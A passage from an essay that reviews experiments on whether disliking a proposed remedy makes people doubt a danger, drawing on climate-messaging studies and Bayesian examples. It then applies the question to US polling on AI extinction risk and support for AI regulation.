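In the main study, six of the ten messages changed more than one of the attitudes that the team had said in advance it would measure, by 1 to 4 percentage points. No message increased donations to environmental causes. *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026), written for Stanford, reported that messages about the scientific consensus did most to convince people that temperatures had risen over the past century, but even those moved belief by only a few points. Voelkel told them that each such message helps a little rather than fixing the problem at once.

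The messages also persuaded Republicans and Democrats about equally. Voelkel and colleagues consider this inconsistent with theories that a message works better when it targets a particular audience. Solution aversion is one such theory, because it predicts that a market-friendly remedy will move Republicans much more than Democrats. The results also conflict with Dixon's finding that the consensus message had little effect on conservatives.

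It is unclear whether any of the ten messages was remedy-based, so there is no result to report for one. Voelkel and colleagues do not name the ten messages or the three replicated strategies in their abstract, and Reinhart and Pobis identify only the consensus messages. Campbell and Kay are among the megastudy's 25 authors, as are other researchers known for earlier experiments on climate messages, so the team may have invited people whose work it was testing. That makes a test of the 2014 idea plausible, but authorship does not prove it.

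If one of the ten messages did promote free-market solutions, its average effect on any of the attitudes was 4 points at most, and not much larger among Republicans. An effect like the 32-point gap of 2014 would have been easy to detect. If the team divided participants equally among the ten messages and a comparison group, each group had about 1,230 people. If 40% of them were Republicans, the margin of error for Republicans on a yes-or-no question would be about 6 points, compared with 28 points in Study 2.

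Small differences in effect between the parties would be harder to detect. On the same assumptions, the margin of error for the difference between a message's effects on Republicans and on Democrats would be about 9 points, though ratings on a finer scale would narrow it. Even so, "little difference between parties" is stronger evidence against a large difference than against a modest one.

A free-market message would also test only half of the theory. The megastudy's messages were meant to persuade, so one of them could show whether an attractive remedy raises belief, but not whether a disliked remedy lowers it. Yet in the American half of Kahan's experiment, it was the emission-limits story that widened the gap. A weak result for a free-market message would be compatible with a stronger reaction against regulation.

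Even if none of the ten messages concerned a remedy, the megastudy is a useful benchmark. Experienced researchers tested the best-known messages in their field, and none moved attitudes by more than 4 points. A change of remedy would need eight times that effect to produce the gap found in 2014. That is possible, but anyone who expects it would need to explain why remedies would work so much better than the other messages.

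An earlier meta-analysis, published in 2021, points to a similar benchmark. It combined 76 experiments on climate attitudes, with 76,033 people, and found an average effect of 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move about 3 people in 100 across the midpoint of a scale. Support for policies was harder to change than beliefs were. Solution aversion requires something like this pattern, because dislike of a policy can change a belief only if the belief is held less firmly than the dislike. But party loyalty could produce the same pattern if it fixed people's views on policy more firmly than their views on the science.

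The megastudy is less informative about why messages work. The most effective ones changed several possible causes of persuasion at once, so Voelkel and colleagues could not single out one of them. If a free-market message had succeeded, they would have had the same difficulty explaining why.

### Doubt as an excuse for taking $20

Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, tested whether people come to doubt climate science when doubt would excuse selfish behaviour. They surveyed a sample of 4,000 American adults matched to the population by age, sex, income, region and education.

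One group of about 800 people could take a $20 donation from a climate charity and keep the money. A control group of about the same size could only choose which of two climate charities would receive the donation. Both groups then guessed how many out of 100 climate scientists doubt that humans are the main cause of global warming. People who had just taken money from a climate charity would have a reason to guess high.

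Participants who could keep the money did not guess higher than the control group, averaging 33.3 compared with 35.6. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 5.3 fewer doubting scientists to 0.8 more, so any average increase in doubt was probably tiny. The question could detect real disagreement, because Republicans in the control group guessed 13 points higher than Democrats.

Other participants chose between an accurate video about climate change and one that played the problem down. About half picked the slanted video whether or not they were offered the money (49.7% with the offer, 51.5% without). Another group knew about the videos when they decided whether to keep the $20. They kept it slightly more often (44% compared with 41%), but chance could easily explain the difference.

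This is good evidence against one kind of motivated reasoning, but nobody in the experiment read about a remedy. The motive was also weak. Only one participant in ten could win extra payment, and in the groups that guessed about scientists, a winner had an even chance of being paid for the guess instead, so the $20 offer was worth about $1 on average. A coal miner or an oil investor has far more to lose from a carbon tax. Most participants didn't take the money from the donation, and some of them may have felt more committed to the climate afterwards, which would have offset any extra doubt among those who did take it.

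Stoetzer and Zimmermann interpret their results in two ways. Motivated reasoning may play only a small part in climate beliefs, or people may be protecting a group identity, which a $20 offer does not threaten. The second interpretation fits the evidence on political parties.

### Republicans, their leaders and their neighbours' opinions

Many Republicans oppose climate policy without denying climate change. *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman, 2018) reports national surveys from 2014 and 2016 in which most Republicans believed in climate change, though less strongly than Democrats did. Republicans who accepted climate change could still oppose a policy because Democrats backed it.

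These people are hard to explain with a strong version of solution aversion. If disliking a policy regularly made people deny the problem, few people would accept the problem but reject the policy. However, the theory can allow for exceptions, and belief in climate change and support for climate policy still rose and fell together among Republicans.

Cues from leaders can also change how people respond to a warning. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, showed 1,850 people an appeal about the threat that climate change poses either to the environment or to national security. They attributed it to Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, military officials or climate scientists. The appeal could have more impact when it came from Republican leaders or the military, which strengthens the suspicion that the speeches in Study 2 worked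 partly as party cues.

People who follow politics are likely to notice such cues first. In his experiment with Republicans, Zhou (2016) reported that his messages had effects two to three times as large among people with a strong interest in politics. According to Dixon's paper, as quoted by West, messages urging government or personal action had made Republicans more opposed to both. The politically interested made up about a third of the Republicans in Zhou's sample. If their response was three times the Republican average, they would account for all of that average, and the other two-thirds would have shown no effect. If it was twice the average, they would account for two-thirds of it.

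This matches Tesler's finding that conservatives' doubts about climate change tracked their exposure to political news. It does not rule out solution aversion, because people who follow politics also tend to have stronger opinions about taxes and regulation. Zhou's results, as Dixon describes them, also concern opposition to action rather than disbelief in the danger.

The history of the issue suggests a larger role for party cues. Megan Mullin, a political scientist at Duke, told the Niskanen Center that Democrats and Republicans did not differ over climate change when it first became a public issue, but moved far apart over the following 25 years. Republicans' dislike of regulation was not new, so either the proposed remedies became more concrete and threatening, or party leaders took sides and voters followed them. Mullin thinks both matter. She described opinion as mostly the product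 of political messages and forces, but also said that aversion to solutions "is actually feeding back into beliefs about the problem itself".

Climate adaptation offers another way to separate the problem from the remedy. Adaptation means preparing for the effects of a changing climate, for instance with stronger building codes, while mitigation means reducing the emissions that cause it. In *Republicans In the United States Show Greater Support for Climate-Change Adaptation*, Bayes, Molden and Druckman (2025) surveyed 1,516 Republicans in December 2024 and found that they supported adaptation more than mitigation. Half the participants read about adapting to extreme weather, and the other half read the same phrase with "brought on by human-induced climate change" added. Support was higher when the questions didn't mention climate change, except on questions about what participants would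 do themselves.

In solution aversion, dislike of a remedy makes people doubt the problem, but this experiment found influence in the opposite direction. The actions stayed the same, and naming a problem that many Republicans doubt made them less popular. A survey cannot rule out this reverse causation. Both effects could occur, and the experiment cannot show whether reading about adaptation would make a Republican more willing to accept climate science. The differences were largest among Republicans strongly attached to their party, as expected if party norms are part of the cause.

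### A realistic size for the effect

The best available estimate of the effect of reading about an unwelcome remedy once is Kahan's 0.17 standard deviations. Around the midpoint of a scale, a shift of that size would change the answers of about 7 people in 100. This estimate applies to judgements of a particular study. The effect on belief in climate change as a whole may be smaller, because the same experiment found no significant change in the gap between the cultural groups.

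In Campbell and Kay's survey, Republicans and Democrats were 1.2 standard deviations apart on whether humans are changing the climate. A shift of 0.17 standard deviations would cover about 14% of that gap. Years of hearing about carbon taxes might produce a larger shift, or each reaction might fade before the next one. Changes in climate beliefs can be temporary. Mullin and Patrick Egan found that people are more likely to say there is evidence for climate change just after unusually warm weather, and that the effect fades once the weather returns to normal.

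The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Kahan, Dixon and Palm each found that changing the proposed remedy altered some judgement about climate change, although they disagree about which remedies people resist. The larger studies offer no comparable support for the 32-point gap from 2014, so it would be a mistake to use that figure to forecast how much doubt about AI would disappear if the proposed remedy changed.

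## Can disliking a remedy be a good reason to doubt the danger?

The faults of a licensing scheme are not evidence about the danger it is meant to reduce. Whether people could lose control of advanced AI depends on how the systems work and how people use them, and the systems are no safer if licensing them is slow, costly or unfair. Similarly, dreading surgery gives a patient no reason to think the tumour is smaller. On this view, anyone who finds the danger less likely after hearing about a remedy they dislike has made a mistake.

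Disliking a remedy is not in itself a reason to doubt the danger. But people usually hear about a remedy from the person giving the warning, and they can learn something about that person's motives from it. Someone who already wanted the remedy might have given the warning whether or not it was true.

People may also dislike a remedy because of a general belief that is relevant to the danger. Someone who thinks companies nearly always fix dangerous products to protect their profits will see little use for licences, and will also expect AI companies to fix dangerous systems. They doubt the danger because of that belief, which may be wrong, and not because they dislike licences.

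### What a warning is worth

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much new information should change a belief. For a warning, the result depends on how likely the listener thought the danger was beforehand, and how much more likely the speaker would be to give the warning if the danger were real than if it were not. If the speaker would give the warning in either case, it should not change the listener's belief.

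Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real. (The numbers in this example are invented.) In 100 such situations, the danger would be real in 20 and not real in 80. An expert who gains nothing from any remedy warns 90% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it is not. That makes 18 true warnings and 16 false alarms, so when the listener hears a warning, the chance that the danger is real is 18 in 34, or 53%.

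Now suppose the speaker is an advocate who has wanted to license technology companies for years. The advocate also warns with probability 0.9 if the danger is real, but with probability 0.8 if it is not. There are still 18 true warnings, but now there are 64 false alarms. As a formula, the chance that the danger is real after a warning is:

true warnings / (true warnings + false alarms)

- Expert: (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.34 = 53%
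- Advocate: (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 = 22%

The advocate's warning moves the listener by only two points because the advocate would probably have given it anyway, so the listener is not thinking wishfully. It would take 13 such advocates, judging independently, to move the listener as far as one expert does, and more if they copied each other.

But the discount depends on what the speaker wants, so a listener who likes licensing should apply it too. If only opponents of licensing apply it, either the two groups judge the advocate's honesty differently or something besides the advocate's motive is affecting their judgment.

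The discount applies much less to evidence that others can check than to the advocate's word. If the advocate describes a safety test that anyone can repeat, the result doesn't depend on the advocate's motives, although an advocate may mention only the alarming tests.

Even the advocate's warning raises the estimate slightly. It could push the listener below 20% only if the advocate were more likely to give it when the danger is unreal than when it is real, which would be an odd thing to believe about anyone. One reasonable exception is that a listener may take a weak argument from a keen advocate as a sign that no strong one exists, since an advocate with strong evidence would have presented it.

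### Why honest readers can disagree about the same study

Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, applied this kind of reasoning to climate research. People who want only to be accurate may still reject a study if it conflicts with their existing beliefs or they don't trust its source. People who want the study to be wrong may also reject it. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, describe this as an observational equivalence problem, meaning that two different explanations predict the same data.

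Another invented example shows how large the disagreement can be. Two people read a study that concludes AI is dangerous. Before reading it, one thought the danger 20% likely and the other 80%. Both think there is an even chance that the study is good. A good study reaches the right answer 90% of the time, and a bad one 50%.

For the doubter, a good study would report danger with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and a bad one with probability 0.5. The doubter therefore puts the chance that this study is good at 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.5), or 34%. For the believer, the same calculation gives 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5), or 60%. They disagree about whether the study is probably good, even though they applied the same rule to the same text and neither wanted a particular answer.

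Tappin and colleagues show how this affects the two standard experimental designs. In "outcome switching", researchers describe the same methods to everyone but vary the result, then check whether people find more fault with results they dislike. The two readers above would produce that pattern without being biased. In "party cues", researchers keep the information the same but vary who endorses it. A reader who thinks one party is usually right has reason to treat its endorsement as information. The same objection applies to Campbell and Kay's speeches.

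When researchers do measure prior beliefs, some apparent party bias disappears. In *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) asked Americans to judge arguments for and against human-caused warming. Some had to answer within 28 seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, which left little room for careful thought. Those with time to think gave judgements closer to what they already believed about the climate. Once the researchers took those beliefs into account, thinking did not strengthen the influence of party, as it should have if people use reasoning to defend their party.

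That experiment did not test solution aversion, because its arguments mentioned no policies. The participants' prior beliefs may also have come from wishful thinking years earlier, in which case controlling for them would hide some of the bias the researchers were looking for.

### Observations that could separate the explanations

One way around the problem is to give people a message that would tell an unbiased person nothing about whether its source is reliable. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) asked roughly 1,000 Americans factual questions on crime, climate change and other topics. For each question, they gave a number that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than their number, and had to guess whether it came from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong. Since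 they thought higher and lower were equally likely, neither message gave them any clue about the source.

Participants nevertheless thought that messages favouring their own party's position were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and got the same result. This is good evidence that wishes can affect trust, but the effect was modest. If the ratings centred on 50%, participants treated a welcome message as about 1.2 times as likely to come from a truthful source as from an untruthful one. For comparison, the advocate's warning in the example above was 1.1 times as likely if the danger was real as if it was not, and the expert's was 4.5 times as likely.

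Thaler's result is a problem for anyone who defends doubt as sensible distrust, because the participants' wishes changed their trust. Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* explains in theory how this can happen. A person who wants to keep one belief may adjust others to fit it, such as how biased a newspaper is. Suppose the advocate would in fact raise a false alarm with probability 0.4, but a listener who hates licensing estimates it at 0.8. The listener calculates correctly from that wrong estimate and puts the probability of danger at 22% instead of 36%.

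In principle, people could correct such mistakes by checking how often a source turns out to be right. *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025) found that partisans began with a bias but learned to trust credible sources of either party once they received feedback, although they learned less well when the sources' reliability was more uncertain. Feedback on forecasts of human extinction would come too late to be useful. Listeners can check a forecaster's record on smaller questions, such as when AI systems will acquire a certain ability, but someone can be good at those and still be wrong about extinction.

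Another test is to vary the order in which people learn things. An unbiased person should reach the same final belief whatever the order. If hearing a party's position makes people process later arguments unfairly, it should influence them more when it comes before the arguments. Little and Nunnari (2025) tested this with real American ballot propositions in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* Endorsements from participants' own party influenced them more than twice as much as a good argument did, but it made no difference whether the endorsement came before or after the arguments. That fits people who treat their party's opinion as useful information.

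In a second experiment, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. Among those who learned their side after reading the information, people assigned to argue for the proposition were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people assigned to argue against it. The difference was nearly 12% among those who knew their side from the start, which suggests that having a case to make affected how they read the information. Little and Nunnari suggest that activists, politicians and others who spend their time arguing may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. If so, surveys of the public could show little solution aversion on AI even if it is common among people who debate AI for a living.

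Researchers can also test whether people are reacting to the speaker or to the message. In Bonomi (2024), *Disagreement Spillovers*, people read a recommendation to join a trade agreement, and some also read the same speaker's position on abortion. Those who disagreed with the speaker about abortion were 13 percentage points less likely to support the agreement than people who read only the trade message. The effect vanished when the two messages came from different sources, so people were reacting to the speaker. If dislike of a remedy works the same way, having someone else propose the remedy should remove most of the added doubt about the danger.

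Distrust does not explain everything in Bonomi's experiment either. If disagreement about abortion lowers trust, agreement should raise it, but Bonomi found no such gain. The gain could have been too small to notice if readers had already assumed that the speaker probably shared their views. If they had put the chance at 80%, learning that they were right should have raised support by only about 3 points. But readers of a trade message had no obvious reason to assume that. Bonomi's own explanation is that a moral disagreement makes people more conscious of which group they belong to, and they then move away from whatever the other group seems to believe.

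The result of the geoengineering experiment by Kahan and colleagues is harder to explain as distrust of a speaker, because the remedy and the climate study appeared in separate articles. Readers may have assumed that all climate scientists want the same policies, but the design did not require that assumption.

Two further methods compare people's judgements with what they would have said if they had no reason to be biased. Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of preferences and priors*, ran four studies with 4,010 people, some of whom judged research on political questions without knowing its results. As Hutmacher and colleagues describe the method, participants reported whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it, then rated the quality of a made-up study of the policy. Participants' beliefs and preferences both contributed to the bias. Hutmacher and colleagues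 point out that the two are still hard to separate, since people may believe a policy works because they want it to.

Lilley and Wheaton (2024) compared how people responded to the same information when it was presented as fact and as a hypothetical. According to Little and Nunnari, people changed their beliefs less when the information was real, particularly if it was unwelcome. If someone says in advance that a certain test result would worry them, but is unmoved when a laboratory reports it, it is harder for them to attribute their reaction to prior beliefs.

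Overall, the evidence suggests that people's wishes modestly bias their beliefs, and that a good deal of doubt also comes from ordinary distrust and disagreement. In Stoetzer and Zimmermann's study, a $20 incentive failed to produce climate doubt, which suggests that some wishes are too weak to affect belief.

### Doubting the danger and asking for more proof

Criminal courts demand proof beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is a terrible mistake. A juror who votes to acquit may still think the defendant probably did it. Similarly, a person can think AI is quite likely to be dangerous and still want stronger evidence before agreeing to an expensive policy.

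The required probability depends on the policy. Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm. Licensing would cost 2 units and prevent 40% of the harm, and an international ban would cost 30 units and prevent 90%. A policy is worth adopting, compared with doing nothing, if the probability of the catastrophe exceeds the cost of the policy divided by the harm it would prevent:

- Licensing: 2 / (0.4 × 100) = 5%
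- Ban: 30 / (0.9 × 100) = 33%

A listener who puts the danger at 20% should support licensing and oppose the ban. The expert's warning raises that estimate to 53% and should change the listener's mind about the ban, but the advocate's warning should not. If the listener says "I'm not convinced" about a ban, someone might easily record that as denying the danger, when the listener means only that 20% is too low to justify a ban.

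The same arithmetic can work against people who oppose costly remedies. If human extinction counts as 10,000 units of harm, the threshold for the ban falls to a third of 1%. Opponents can still argue that a ban would not work, that it would do far more than 30 units of harm, or that nobody should make policy by multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms. Otherwise, they can reject the ban only by saying that the danger is almost nonexistent. That could push people who hate the remedy towards outright disbelief in a way that smaller dangers would not. This could plausibly cause solution aversion over AI, though none of the climate experiments tested it.

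People may not separate the question of whether a danger is real from whether they like the remedy. Rigoli, in *Bayes or Pascal*, models motivated reasoning as something like an unconscious decision, in which the value of holding a belief counts along with the evidence for it. On that model, the drawbacks of a ban could lower a person's estimate of the danger. Many people do not see this as a fault. Cusimano and Lombrozo, in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, found that ordinary people think the moral stakes can properly affect how much evidence a belief needs.

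So the bias can take the form of a demand for more proof. Ditto and Lopez found in 1992 that people need less information to reach a conclusion they want than one they don't. Someone may ask for one more study before accepting an unwelcome conclusion, stop looking once they find a welcome one, and sincerely feel careful both times.

A few simple checks can test whether a demand for proof is fair. The person should be able to say beforehand what evidence would be enough, and should not ask for more once it arrives. They should also require less evidence for a less burdensome remedy. Someone who wants conclusive proof before a ban has no obvious reason to want the same proof before voluntary testing. Another check is how much evidence the person needed to conclude that licensing would ruin the industry. The same check applies to supporters of a pause who concluded that it would do little harm.

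Psychologists cannot say exactly when caution becomes bias, because experiments can show which standard people follow when they judge unwelcome claims but cannot determine which one they should follow. Hutmacher and colleagues describe two such standards. Under the first, it is rational to examine unwelcome claims more critically, provided that one's existing views rest on good reasons. Under the second, people should judge a study by its methods whether or not they like the result.

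### Explaining a belief does not refute it

Suppose a critic proves that a man doubts AI catastrophic risk only because he hates regulation. This explains the man's doubt but gives no evidence about AI. If the critic concluded from it that the danger is real, he would commit the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim true or false by where the belief came from. The man's conclusion could be correct even if his reasoning is poor.

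Discounting a warning because of the advocate's motives can be reasonable. A listener who learns that the advocate would have given the warning anyway can ignore it and return to the earlier estimate of 20%. The listener would commit the same fallacy by treating the motive as proof that there is no danger and dropping the estimate to zero.

Each side can accuse the other of believing what suits it. Little and Nunnari observe that people on both sides of political arguments are often equally sure that only the other side is biased. The Alignment Forum post *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* applies the point to AI risk researchers and describes them as "a little to a lot overconfident".

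Research on political bias gives neither side much reason to think itself exempt. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto and colleagues, 2018) combined many experiments on partisan bias and found nearly the same average in American liberals (a correlation of 0.235) and conservatives (0.255), roughly half a standard deviation in each case. Baron and Jost objected that experiments of this kind were likely to find equal bias, and Ditto, Clark and colleagues replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*. The averages include the effects of prior beliefs as well as wishes. Equal bias between liberals and conservatives also would not guarantee equal bias between people who fear AI and people who don't.

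Suppose, though, that both accusations are true. An AI executive with a fortune in stock options has a 90% chance of saying there is no danger if there is none, and an 80% chance of saying so if the danger is real. The reassurance lowers the listener's estimate of the probability of danger from 20% to about 18%. If the listener also hears the advocate's warning, and the two speakers made up their minds separately, the estimate returns to exactly 20%. To change it, the listener needs evidence about AI systems that does not depend on either speaker's word.

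## Do people who oppose AI regulation doubt the danger more?

A 2023 survey asked the same group of Americans about the danger of advanced AI and about slowing it down or banning it. Those who opposed these remedies tended to see less danger, and the link was strong. Most newer polls report answers about the danger and the remedies separately, but they still show how many people doubt the danger and how many oppose each remedy, which together limit how much of the doubt could come from dislike of the remedy.

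### How many people doubt the danger

The number of doubters depends heavily on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not. Four months earlier, the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters and found that only 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, according to its *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

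These results are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can call it unlikely and still be very concerned. That person has largely accepted the warning, so the share of people who are unconcerned (25%) is a better estimate of how many doubt the danger than the share who do not expect extinction.

Differences in wording also make it hard to measure change over time. In an earlier YouGov poll of 20,810 adults, 19% were very concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 27% were somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac's "very concerned" group was twice as large, at 38%. But Quinnipiac asked only whether AI could threaten human survival, and its poll followed weeks of news about rogue AI agents. Concern has probably risen, though by less than the gap between the two figures. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported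 another high figure that September.

Some survey questions mix the danger with the remedy. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that half of Americans think advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies develop it without proper safeguards. A person who considers safeguards useless or harmful cannot easily answer that question, and a "no" could be about either the danger or the safeguards.

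People can also believe in the danger without treating it as a priority. In The Argument's poll, 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI. More than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely therefore ranked at least two other issues above AI. If applied to AI, Kafka and colleagues' measure of importance would group most believers with people who see no danger at all.

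### How many people oppose the remedies

Few Americans oppose AI regulation in general. When YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April 2026, three-quarters wanted more regulation of AI, 9% wanted no change, and 4% wanted less. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did majorities in every party.

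Support varies more when pollsters name a specific remedy. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report by an advocacy group, found that voters preferred required safeguards to both a ban and no regulation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found in September that the public wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The Quinnipiac and AI Policy Institute polls give these figures:

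| Remedy | In favour | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 86% | AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 |
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% (9% opposed) | Quinnipiac University Poll, adults, September 2026 |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show they can control it | 82% | AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 |
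| Slowing down development | 47% | Quinnipiac University Poll, adults, September 2026 |
| Stopping development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated | 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll, adults, September 2026 |

The policies with 82% and 30% support are similar, since both would halt some development until companies meet a safety condition. Much of the difference in support probably comes from the format of the polls. Quinnipiac asked people to choose one of four options for the pace of development, so anyone who could accept a halt but preferred a slowdown chose the slowdown. The AI Policy Institute measured support for a single statement, so the same person could count as a supporter of a halt in its poll but not in Quinnipiac's.

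People can also want a rule without trusting the government to enforce it. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 41% of Americans had not too much confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively and another 26% had none, up from 21% in August 2024. If Pew's combined 67% and YouGov's 75% describe the same public, at least 42% of Americans want more regulation but have little or no confidence in the government to do it effectively.

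People can oppose state AI laws without opposing AI regulation in general. In YouGov's poll, 31% supported letting the federal government block states from passing their own AI laws, but only 4% wanted less regulation overall. At least 27% of respondents therefore supported blocking state laws without wanting less regulation, and some of them may prefer a single national rule. A researcher who treated opposition to state laws as dislike of regulation would misclassify these respondents.

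### Democrats and Republicans mostly agree

Campbell and Kay set out to explain a large party gap over climate science, but the parties don't differ that much on AI. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's report on a YouGov survey, said that 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. When YouGov asked more generally about any technology ending the human race, there was a moderate gap in the other direction, with 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans concerned.

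The parties are also close on most remedies. Support for the off switch was 88% among Democrats and 83% among Republicans. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes an earlier academic survey in which the figures were 66% and 54%. Party made no significant difference in that survey once the researchers accounted for ideology and demographics.

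The Rutgers survey also found a partisan reversal in confidence in AI that resembles a response to party cues. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did. Donald Trump, who opposes slowing AI development, had returned to the White House in between. Yet most Republicans still wanted strict regulation, so their growing confidence in AI did not come with widespread dislike of the remedy.

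International action divides the parties more. Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 voters in May and found that six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. Republicans favoured some security measures more than Democrats did. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, Republican support for export controls was 11 points higher. If disliking a remedy does make Republicans doubt the danger, an international treaty is more likely to have that effect than a domestic safety standard.

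### Danger and remedy in the same people

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults conducted from May to July 2023. Its measure of perceived risk was each respondent's average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, with four statements. One was that AI is likely to cause human extinction. The other three were that robots or AIs may harm the respondent, people in the United States, and future generations.

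They also built two measures of support for remedies. One, support for slowing AI, combined views on public campaigns and on government regulation. The other, support for bans, covered bans on AI smarter than humans, on the data centres that could train it, and on sentient AI.

Perceived risk had a correlation of 0.60 with support for slowing AI and 0.64 with support for bans, which is strong for survey attitudes. People who saw less risk were much less likely to support either remedy.

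The risk measure covers more than catastrophic risk, because someone could score high by worrying about personal harm. The extinction statement had the least agreement, averaging 3.86, just below the midpoint of 4. Support averaged 4.79 for slowing AI and 4.71 for bans, so many people apparently supported drastic remedies without expecting extinction. Bullock and colleagues do not report how agreement with the extinction statement alone relates to support for the remedies.

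Part of the correlation may also come from how people answer surveys. Most of the questions had respondents rate their agreement with a statement, and some people tend to agree with whatever they read, which would raise their scores for both perceived risk and support for remedies. Bullock and colleagues checked whether a single factor dominated the answers and found that it accounted for 37% of the variation, below the 50% that researchers usually treat as a warning sign. They acknowledge that this check is not definitive.

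If a common cause explained the link between perceived risk and support for the remedies, the link should disappear among people who are alike in that respect. The researchers controlled for trust in governments, AI companies and AI technologies, along with political orientation, age, sex, income, education, race and exposure to AI. Perceived risk still strongly predicted support for both remedies. Their test statistics imply remaining correlations of about 0.49 with support for slowing AI and 0.55 with support for bans. Trust and politics therefore explain some of the link but not most of it, unless the survey measured them badly.

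Distrust of government is an especially poor candidate for a common cause, because people with less trust in government saw more risk from AI, with a correlation of −0.31 on the most direct question. Trust in AI companies is more plausible, because people who trusted them saw less risk and were also less keen on slowing AI. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier, with Republicans the most trusting group.

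The regression cannot show which attitude came first. Bullock and colleagues treated perceived risk as the cause and support for remedies as the result, but they say their data could not test causation and that experiments should be used to test it.

Comparing slowing AI with banning it does not settle the direction of causation either. If more threatening remedies create more doubt, as Kay suggested, the link between doubt and opposition should be stronger for bans, and it was, slightly. But the same result would be expected if doubt caused the opposition, because people need a bigger reason to accept a ban than a slowdown. Conservatives also showed little sign of greater aversion to these remedies. Before the researchers controlled for trust and risk, conservatives were slightly more supportive of bans than liberals were, and no different on slowing AI.

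Later polling found a similar link for job losses. In a March 2026 survey, people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were more likely to want to restrict it, according to CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do*. Few people would suggest that they made up this expectation to justify the restrictions, though the figures alone can't rule that out.

### Values and expertise

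Cultural values could lead people both to oppose AI regulation and to doubt the danger, in a way that party and trust do not capture. In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 technology workers in spring 2021. They found that individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk and scepticism about technology were all important predictors of attitudes to AI. Individualism and egalitarianism come from the same theory of values that Kahan and colleagues used in the geoengineering experiment.

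Survey respondents also said whether they expected AI to benefit them or society. Those expectations predicted support for using AI but not views on governing it. This counts against a simple version of solution aversion in which people resist rules mainly because rules would take away AI's benefits.

However, the researchers assumed that values shape attitudes to AI and not the reverse, which is reasonable because few people would have changed their whole outlook because of AI in 2021. The survey covered AI in general and six uses of it, such as medical diagnosis, policing and weapons, so it is better evidence that values affect views on AI policy than that they affect belief in a catastrophe.

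The technology workers were more supportive of using AI than the public was, but no more supportive of regulating it. They were master's students who had just finished a graduate course in AI, and nearly all had worked in computing or another technical field. Their views might differ from those of researchers at leading AI companies, who know more about the systems and have more money at stake.

Technical experience does not seem to make people dismiss the danger. When YouGov asked about technology ending the human race, 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned, compared with 41% of all adults. The Future of Life Institute found that people who knew more about AI were more likely to see its risks as good reasons not to develop expert-level or superhuman systems. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, between about 38% and 51% of AI researchers, depending on the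 question, gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance. We cannot tell from these figures whether the researchers who oppose regulation gave lower estimates.

### Using ChatGPT changed both attitudes

In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) experimentally changed people's experience of AI and then measured both attitudes. In July 2023, they recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom who had ChatGPT accounts. Everyone did three tasks: improving a work email, judging two opposing arguments and answering questions about a difficult text. The researchers randomly chose 504 people to do the tasks with ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to use it.

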